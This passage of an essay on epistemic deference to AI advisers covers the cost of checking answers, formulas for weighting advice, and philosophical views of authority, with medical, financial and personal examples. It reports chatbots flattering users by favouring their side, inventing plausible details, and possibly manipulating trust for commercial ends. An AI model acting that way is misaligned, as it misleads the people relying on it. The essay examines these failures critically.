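One idea accounts for much of this mixed record. Raees and Papangelis describe research suggesting that people weigh the effort of thinking about an answer against what they stand to gain from getting it right. They will look hard at an email to their boss before sending it, but not at an AI's opinion of whether a tweet sounds cheerful. In a simple form, checking pays if

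chance that the answer is wrong × chance that checking reveals it × cost of the mistake > cost of checking

Suppose a chatbot tells a traveller that a hotel meets her needs, and she will lose $120 if it is wrong. Its answers are wrong 5% of the time. She could spend ten minutes checking, which would catch four out of five mistakes, and she values that time at $5. Checking would save her an average of 0.05 × 0.8 × $120, or $4.80, which is slightly less than her time is worth. She is therefore right not to check, even though she will occasionally lose $120.

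A link to the page with the hotel's terms could cut the search to one minute, or 50 cents, and then checking is clearly worthwhile. An honest signal of doubt would help in a different way. Suppose the chatbot marked one answer in five as uncertain, and the marked answers contained most of its mistakes:

| Answers | Chance of a mistake | Average saving from a $5 check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
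| All, with no marks | 5% | $4.80 | No |
| Marked as uncertain (one in five) | 20% | $19.20 | Yes |
| Not marked (four in five) | 1.25% | $1.20 | No |

If she checked only the marked answers, she would find 64% of the chatbot's mistakes with a fifth of the effort of checking everything. A warning on every answer would not save her this effort. If it persuaded her that a tenth of the answers were wrong, she would start checking all of them, at a small loss each time.

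The same reasoning fits several experiments. People have to wait through a compulsory pause whether they think or not, so thinking takes little extra time. The payments in Shaw and Nave's third experiment made mistakes more expensive, and the feedback showed people that mistakes were common. Clarifying questions may make people feel that a mistake is less likely, but in Zheng and colleagues' experiment it wasn't.

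People don't do these sums, and their guesses at the numbers can be badly wrong. Someone who has never caught a chatbot in an error may think the chance of one is near zero. The value of a check also depends heavily on whether it can find the mistake. For the woman with the cough, the check that works is a call to a nurse or doctor, so a chatbot would help her more by telling her which symptoms make that call urgent than by asking her to think again.

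### What users like and what helps them

People dislike some of the changes that improve reliance. Zheng and colleagues note that designs that encourage people to deliberate get lower ratings than those that don't, and Wolczynski and colleagues cite research in which people found an AI's refusals frustrating. Clarifying questions, by contrast, made people more satisfied but less careful. A company that judged its assistant by user satisfaction would have reason to keep the questions, drop the designs that encourage deliberation, and keep the assistant agreeable.

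Commercial pressure can also favour less reliance on AI. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling an assistant to doctors may worry more about over-reliance than under-reliance, because it could be liable when a doctor follows bad advice. Such a company might prefer an assistant that doctors trust too little, and patients would then lose the benefit of some correct diagnoses.

An assistant that estimates a user's trust could offer a reason for doubt when the user is most inclined to believe it, but its owner could also have it recommend a product at that moment. Srinivasan and Thomason oppose using such estimates to manipulate people, and they ask developers to tell users when an assistant is tracking their trust.

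## When deferring to an AI adviser is warranted

The basic case for deference is that a person who follows a more accurate adviser makes fewer mistakes. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, the user would have got 60 right on her own and 80 by always following the AI. If she had kept her own answer in a random half of their disagreements, she would have got about 70 right.

A person who can't tell when a more reliable adviser is wrong chooses the answer that is less likely to be right each time they overrule it. Philosophers call this the track-record argument, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz used it to defend authority in general.

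### How much weight the advice deserves

A person making a numerical estimate can also choose a figure between her own and the adviser's. The best figure depends on how large each one's errors tend to be and whether the two tend to err in the same direction.

Assume that neither of them is biased, meaning that neither guesses too high or too low on average. Let s be the spread (standard deviation) of her errors, a the spread of the adviser's errors, and r the correlation between the two. If she gives the advice a weight of w, her final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the adviser's. The average square of that error is

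(1 − w)²s² + w²a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s·a

Plotted against w, this is normally a U-shaped curve. At its lowest point the slope is zero:

−2(1 − w)s² + 2wa² + 2(1 − 2w)·r·s·a = 0

Solving for w gives

best weight = (s² − r·s·a) / (s² + a² − 2·r·s·a)

Suppose the woman with the cough guesses medical prices with errors whose spread is $20, and the chatbot's errors have a spread of $10. If the errors are independent, the best weight is 400/500, or 0.8. If she guesses that an X-ray costs $100 and the chatbot estimates $130, she should settle on $124. If the correlation is 0.5, the best weight is 300/300, or 1, and she should adopt the chatbot's $130. The table gives the spread of her final errors at different weights:

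| Weight on the advice | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $20.0 | $20.0 |
| 0.5 | $11.2 | $13.2 |
| 0.8 | $8.9 | $10.6 |
| 1 | $10.0 | $10.0 |

In this example, a correlation of 0.5 means that her error is the chatbot's error plus further error of her own, so her guess adds nothing to the chatbot's. That could happen if she got her figure from the same sort of websites the chatbot learned from. With a correlation of 0.8, the best weight is 1.33, so she should go past the advice. This is because she would tend to make the chatbot's mistakes on a larger scale, so a guess below the chatbot's would suggest that the chatbot was also too low.

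An independent guess should get some weight even when it is twice as inaccurate as the advice. But people usually give their own guesses far more than the 20% that is warranted here. Participants in the experiments that Bailey and colleagues pooled moved 48% of the way towards good-sounding advice. If the woman did the same, the errors in her final estimate would have a spread of about $11.50, even if the errors in her own guess were independent of the chatbot's, so she would do better to copy the chatbot.

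She doesn't know these spreads, and she may think her guesses are better than they are. The formula also assumes that the adviser is unbiased, which is doubtful when a chatbot leans towards what the user already thinks.

### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

An epistemic authority is, roughly, someone better placed than oneself to know the truth about some subject. Zagzebski (2014), in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*, argues that an authority's belief should replace a person's other reasons for or against that belief rather than be added to them. Her argument builds on Raz's account of political authority, which holds, roughly, that an authority is justified if people act better on the reasons they already have by doing what it says than by trying to act on those reasons directly. In Zagzebski's version, a person may treat someone as an authority if she conscientiously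 judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what the authority believes than by working it out herself.

Zagzebski wanted to show that traditional authorities, including the Catholic Church, are compatible with modern ideas about autonomy. Her account also allows an object or even a strategy to be an authority, according to *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

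On the rival view, the total evidence view, an authority's word is one piece of evidence, perhaps very strong, that a person should weigh with everything else she knows. Those who favour replacement also disagree among themselves. In *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), Arnon Keren agrees that an authority's word replaces other reasons, but denies that Raz's justification carries over from politics to belief.

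A standard case against replacement involves a trusted doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills every hour. If the doctor's word has replaced all the patient's own reasons, the patient seems to have no grounds for refusing. Defenders of replacement answer that he should stop treating the doctor as an authority on this question. He may be 99% sure that the doctor knows more about his treatment than he does, but he is even more sure that nobody should take 4,000 pills an hour. This is a good answer, but it concedes something to the total evidence view, because the patient has to use his own knowledge to decide whether the doctor is still an authority.

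People can also go wrong when they add their own reasons to an authority's judgment. Suppose the woman tells the chatbot that she has had several coughs like this and they all cleared up, and the chatbot then estimates an 80% chance that this one will clear up by itself. If she raises the figure to 90% because of her earlier coughs, she counts the same evidence twice.

Her own evidence should change her mind only if the chatbot has not taken it into account. Perhaps she forgot to mention that she has been losing weight. She may not know how much this matters, so she should tell the chatbot and ask again instead of adjusting the 80% herself. People can rarely go back to a human expert so easily. She should mention the weight loss without hinting at the answer she hopes for, because chatbots tend to agree with their users.

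She also cannot be certain that the chatbot knows better than she does. Suppose she is 90% sure that it does, and that she would have put the chance at 50% without it. A reasonable compromise is to weight the chatbot's figure and her own by how likely each is to be the better one, which gives 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50%, or 77%. Her own opinion then counts for something, as the total evidence view requires, but 77% is so close to 80% that she would almost certainly do the same thing either way. The choice between the two views matters much more when she is only 60% sure that the chatbot knows better.

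Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that replacing one's own reasons with an adviser's verdict is riskier when the adviser is an AI than when it is a person. An AI's good record may lead users to assume that it has already considered whatever they know. Lange also thinks AI systems lack the signs of trouble that human experts show, such as hesitating or contradicting themselves. And if an AI gives a verdict without reasons, a doctor who drops her own reasons in favor of it has no other reasons to replace them.

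These points apply better to a program that labels scans than to a chatbot, which can state doubts and give reasons when asked. But this weakens Lange's case only a little, because a chatbot's stated confidence may not match its accuracy, and its reasons may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Lange prefers a version of the total evidence view in which users defer to a reliable AI by default but stop when they have specific reasons to doubt it. He thinks few current systems meet his standard of reliability. Some medical imaging tools come close, because they do one well-defined job, have been clinically validated and let doctors question odd results.

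### Whether an AI can be an authority at all

Some accounts of epistemic authority rule out machines because they require an authority to have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for them. Other accounts require only that the authority be better placed to provide reliable knowledge. Lange favours these and thinks philosophers should drop the belief requirement because some AI systems already obviously serve as authorities. A critic could reply that people also rely on thermometers without regarding them as authorities.

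In *Experts or Authorities?*, Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024) argue that an AI system cannot be an expert because it lacks the intellectual abilities that expertise requires. They argue that a person who has learned to use such a system well can form a "hybrid" agent with it, which can be both an expert and an authority. Their view fits the Oxford medical trial, in which the models identified conditions well when researchers gave them the full scenario, but people using the same models did badly. On this view, a woman who leaves out her main symptom is not consulting an expert, even if the model is very good.

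In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend comparing AI to human experts. They say the comparison is meant only to show that an AI can be a source of authority and trust, which is a weaker claim than saying it is an expert. They also argue that the same thing could be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

Another option is to leave the concepts as they are. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, notes that most accounts of testimony require an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. He proposes that philosophers reason about an AI *as if* it were a person giving testimony, without claiming that it is one. This works only where the AI resembles a person in the respects the argument depends on. For example, an argument about how often an adviser is right may apply to a chatbot, but one that relies on the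 adviser's fear of losing her reputation does not.

This dispute matters little for the woman with the cough. She needs to know whether she will do better by following the advice, and a system without beliefs can still be more accurate than she is. The dispute matters more for questions of responsibility, such as whether anyone has vouched for the advice and can answer for it if it is wrong.

### Goldman's tests for choosing an expert

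People who most need an expert often struggle most to recognise one. Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a layperson can decide which of two rival experts to believe. Bell points out that people now face the same problem with rival AI systems. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence a layperson can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals by qualified people, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

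A layperson who cannot follow a technical argument between human experts may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other avoids them. This sign is much less useful with chatbots, because a chatbot can answer almost any objection fluently and can usually argue the opposite case equally well. In the index fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, the chatbot was persuasive even when it argued for the worse fund.

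Different chatbots may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. The woman would have stronger evidence if a nurse who had not consulted a chatbot agreed with her chatbot's advice.

A chatbot has no medical licence, but published test results and regulators' approvals serve a similar purpose. They can mislead users, however, if they don't show how well people do with the model's help. The models' own scores in the Oxford trial, for example, did not show this.

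The adviser's interests are harder to assess. A chatbot has no career to advance, and Lange counts AI's freedom from social and economic pressure as a possible advantage over human experts. But a chatbot's owner is under economic pressure, and training on users' approval can bias a chatbot even when nobody has a product to sell. People can at least ask a human adviser how she is paid. A chatbot's owner may disclose that it takes advertising, but users can't easily find out how much this affects a particular answer.

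An adviser's past results are the best of the five kinds of evidence when someone can eventually check the answers. AI systems are in one respect easier to assess than people, because testers can ask a chatbot thousands of questions with known answers and repeat the test whenever the company changes the model. The results are informative only if the test questions resemble the user's own and she is using the tested version.

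A good record can also be luck. If 1,000 advisers each flipped a coin every year to predict whether the stock market would rise or fall, about 31 would be right five years in a row.

Applying these tests takes some expertise. The woman with the cough can hardly judge whether a set of test cases resembles her own case, or whether the answers were marked correctly, so she will usually have to rely on independent testers. She is still trusting someone, but testers can put far more work into assessing a chatbot than any one user could.

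### Not knowing where the AI is weak

Even a chatbot with good test results may be excellent on one question and poor on another that looks much the same. If the user can't tell which question it handles well, deferring on either might seem reckless.

Always following an AI adviser can be reasonable even if the user can't tell when it is less reliable. Suppose 90 of 100 questions are routine and ten are unusual. The chatbot gets 90% of the routine questions and 50% of the unusual ones right, while the user gets 70% of each kind right and can't tell them apart. She would get 70 right on her own and 86 by always following the chatbot. If she could recognise the unusual questions and answer those herself, she would get 88, only two more than by always following the chatbot.

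The objection is stronger when mistakes on unusual questions do more harm. If she always follows the chatbot, she makes nine mistakes on routine questions and five on unusual ones, compared with 27 and three on her own. Deferring therefore spares her 18 routine mistakes but adds two unusual ones, so she is better off relying on herself if an unusual mistake does more than nine times as much harm as a routine one. In medicine it could easily do so, if the routine questions are about colds and the unusual ones about bleeding on the brain.

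She would do even better to find someone who can recognise the unusual cases. This is one of the strongest reasons to ask a nurse or doctor about serious symptoms, even when a chatbot's average accuracy is high.

### Indifference to truth

Michael Hicks and colleagues (2024) argue that chatbots are "bullshitters" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who has to keep track of the truth to hide it. On this view, a chatbot produces likely sequences of words without aiming at the truth, even when what it says is true.

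*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes language models as completing patterns in language instead of forming beliefs about the world. It warns that plausible wording can take the place of evaluation and give people "the feeling of knowing without the labor of judgment".

Whether the word "bullshit" fits is debatable. Fisher (2024) points out that the usual definitions assume a bullshitter has mental states, which a chatbot may not have. Wyatt, in *Output first*, proposes setting Frankfurt's account aside and judging language models by the quality of their output.

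Wyatt's approach seems right for deciding whether to defer. A thermometer has no concern for the truth either, but people sensibly trust it because its readings depend on the temperature. A human bullshitter is a bad guide because his words depend on his aims, such as impressing his listeners. Deference to a chatbot should therefore rest on how closely its answers depend on the facts, which testers can measure for many kinds of question.

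The objection does give reason to expect trouble wherever the most plausible or most welcome answer differs from the true one. *Learning from AI's Bullshit* (Landes, 2025) mentions an AI's advice to add glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on. An answer that absurd is fairly harmless because people notice it. The film questions used by Marcoccia and colleagues better illustrate the danger, because the AI's invented details sounded right and most people accepted them.

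Landes and colleagues argue that an AI's indifference to truth stops mattering when a person weighs the reasons it gives instead of deferring to it. People can learn from a good point even if they think the speaker is lying. If someone is buying a bike for a flat, paved ride to work and a friend says a mountain bike would be slow and uncomfortable, the buyer can see this for himself, whatever he thinks of the friend's opinions on bikes.

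Weighing the reasons works well when the person can assess the whole argument, as the cyclist can. But most advice rests partly on facts that the person has to take on trust. If a chatbot recommends a scan because the woman's symptoms suggest a particular disease, she can follow the reasoning but still has to rely on the chatbot's claim about what her symptoms suggest. Weighing reasons therefore reduces deference but seldom eliminates it.

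### Understanding and autonomy

A person who defers may end up with a true belief that she doesn't understand. Christoph Jäger raises this objection to Zagzebski in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015). He regards understanding as one of a rational person's main aims, and it is hard to see how she could gain it by replacing her reasons with the mere fact that an authority believes something.

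People accept this loss of understanding all the time. A person who insisted on understanding everything she believed would have very few beliefs. Landes and colleagues give the example of a physicist who says that there are more than four phases of matter. Listeners believe it because the physicist seems to know, and nobody expects them to verify it.

Understanding the reasons for advice is most useful when circumstances change. If the woman knows only that the chatbot told her to wait a week, she won't know what to do when she develops a fever on the third day. If she knows that it said to wait because she had no fever, she will realise that the advice no longer applies. A chatbot can give such reasons along with its recommendation, so she can defer to it now and come to understand the reasons later. She could also report the fever and ask again, but only if she knew that the fever mattered.

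Some worry that a person who lets an AI decide what she believes loses her autonomy. Zagzebski thinks this confuses autonomy with self-reliance, and writes that "Believing on authority is a demand of conscientious self-governance." A self-governing person tries to believe what is true, so if she has good grounds to think that someone else is more likely to find the truth, then by her own standards she should believe that person.

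Zagzebski's argument is convincing as long as the person has actually made that judgment and would revise it if the authority started to go wrong. It does not justify the deference of someone who asks a chatbot out of habit and has never considered how good it is, even if the chatbot happens to be excellent. Deferring for years may also weaken the skill people need to notice when the authority is failing, although the evidence for this is weak. Lange thinks his account reduces this risk because people have to stay alert to reasons for not deferring. It is doubtful that they would stay alert when those reasons almost never arise.

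### Moral questions

Many people who would defer to a doctor about medication see a problem with deferring on moral questions. Landes and colleagues describe someone who believes that eating meat is immoral solely because a friend, a priest or an ethics professor says so.

The philosopher Alison Hills, a leading critic of moral deference, objects among other things that it limits moral growth. Someone who has merely adopted the verdict that eating meat is wrong doesn't understand why it is wrong, so she can't explain it to anyone else or work out whether the same reasons apply to eggs or leather. Landes and colleagues also cite other critics, who object that moral deference is inauthentic or unvirtuous, or that it deprives a person's community of her contribution to its moral thinking.

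These objections are mostly about how deference affects the person who defers, while defenders of deference tend to focus on the consequences for others. Suppose a manager must dismiss one of two employees, and an AI adviser judges such cases more fairly than she does. If she decides for herself and gets it wrong, her moral growth does not help the employee who loses his job. According to Landes and colleagues, many advocates of artificial moral advisers reason this way, and some would let an AI take over moral decisions completely.

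Zagzebski also defends authority in morality and religion. She argues that people can recognise wisdom even in figures from distant times, such as Socrates and the Buddha, and have no better option than to trust the wisest. The philosopher John Cottingham objected that moral outlooks are partly products of historical accident, so judgments about who is wise may be too. Zagzebski agrees that this is a serious danger but thinks long traditions protect the insights of the wise from changes in fashion.

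An AI adviser makes Cottingham's difficulty worse. Nobody can check a chatbot's moral verdicts against an agreed set of answers, so its record can't justify trusting it on moral questions the way it could on drug doses. The formula for the best weight doesn't help either, because it requires a right answer against which to measure each party's errors. People could also judge Socrates partly by how he lived, but a chatbot has no life to compare with its advice.

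Deference can be partial. If a manager respects an adviser who thinks she is being unfair, she has some reason to reconsider, even if the adviser doesn't say why. She might then discover that she has been favouring an employee she likes. She would have deferred to the adviser on whether to reconsider the question, but answered it herself.

Some philosophers propose designing AI advisers to encourage this kind of reflection, for example through Socratic dialogue, in which the AI asks questions that lead users to examine their own views. More generally, an AI could offer reasons on moral questions and let the user decide. Landes and colleagues think this approach would avoid most objections to moral deference and let people develop their moral abilities.

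The proposal is attractive, but reasons can steer people as effectively as verdicts. If a chatbot gives the manager four reasons to keep one employee and one to keep the other, she will have little doubt about which it recommends. She may also skim the reasons and choose the side with more of them, and the experiments by Landes and colleagues could not show how often people do this. To avoid giving a disguised verdict, an adviser would have to make the best case for each side, and nobody has shown that ordinary users would want this or tolerate it for long.

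### A drug interaction, an investment and a quarrel

Despite their disagreements, the two views of authority give similar practical guidance. Both require good grounds for thinking that the AI is more reliable than the user on the kind of question she is asking. Lange then lists four reasons to withhold deference or reconsider it:

- The question is outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable.
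- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A human or AI authority of comparable reliability disagrees.
- The user has reasons of her own that the AI has plausibly not considered.

Lange says the user should defer if none of these applies. Someone who holds the replacement view can accept the list, because each item gives the user a reason to doubt that the AI is an authority on her question or has the evidence it needs. Critics of moral deference would add that the user should not defer on moral questions.

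Suppose a woman who takes a blood thinner asks an AI whether she can also take the antibiotic her doctor prescribed for a cough. Researchers have studied many drug interactions, so the question usually has an answer, and she has no opinion of her own worth weighing against the AI's. If independent testers have found the AI accurate on drug interactions, she should defer to it and has little need to understand the chemistry.

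The main risk is that the AI lacks some fact about her, such as a herbal remedy or an old kidney problem that she didn't think to mention, so she should prefer an AI that asks for a full list of her medicines and conditions. A general chatbot that nobody has tested on drug interactions doesn't meet the basic requirement of reliability, but its answers can still be useful. If it warns her against the combination, she has good reason to call a pharmacist before taking the next dose, because the call takes little effort and a dangerous interaction could do serious harm. She should still call if it tells her the combination is safe. If the pharmacist disagrees with the AI, she should stop deferring to it until she knows why.

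Whether an investor should defer to an AI depends on what she asks. Suppose she has $10,000 to invest for 20 years and is choosing between two funds that hold the same shares. One charges 0.2% a year and the other 1.2%. If the shares grow by 5% a year before fees, she will end up with about $25,500 in the cheaper fund and $21,100 in the more expensive one. She can reasonably rely on an AI for this sort of calculation, and she can check the fees on the funds' websites and the arithmetic with a calculator.

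If she asks which company's shares will do best next year, she has no good reason to defer. Few advisers of any kind can show that they reliably predict this, and some of those with impressive records have just been lucky. She should also be more careful if the AI's owner earns money from the products it recommends. Lange mentions specialised financial systems that come close to deserving deference, but unlike a chatbot on someone's phone, these undergo continuous audits and work alongside human experts.

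How much risk an investor should take depends partly on her circumstances and preferences. An AI can tell her how far share prices have fallen in past crashes, but she knows better than it does whether she may need the money next year and whether she would panic and sell. Its advice will improve if she tells it these things, but it still can't decide for her how much a comfortable retirement is worth compared with a holiday now.

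A quarrel with a friend meets almost none of the conditions for deferring. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she is right to be angry with a friend who repeated something she had told her in confidence. Nobody has shown that chatbots judge such disputes reliably, and Cheng and colleagues found that they systematically favour the user. The chatbot has heard only one side. The woman also knows things about the friendship that would take hours to explain, and whether she should forgive her friend is a moral question.

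She can still use the chatbot without deferring to it. She could ask for the most charitable explanation of what her friend did, or describe the quarrel as if she were the friend and see whether the answer changes. If the answer favours whoever is asking, she will know to ignore it. The chatbot might also suggest something she had not considered, such as that her friend didn't realise it was a secret, but she would have to ask her friend whether that is true.
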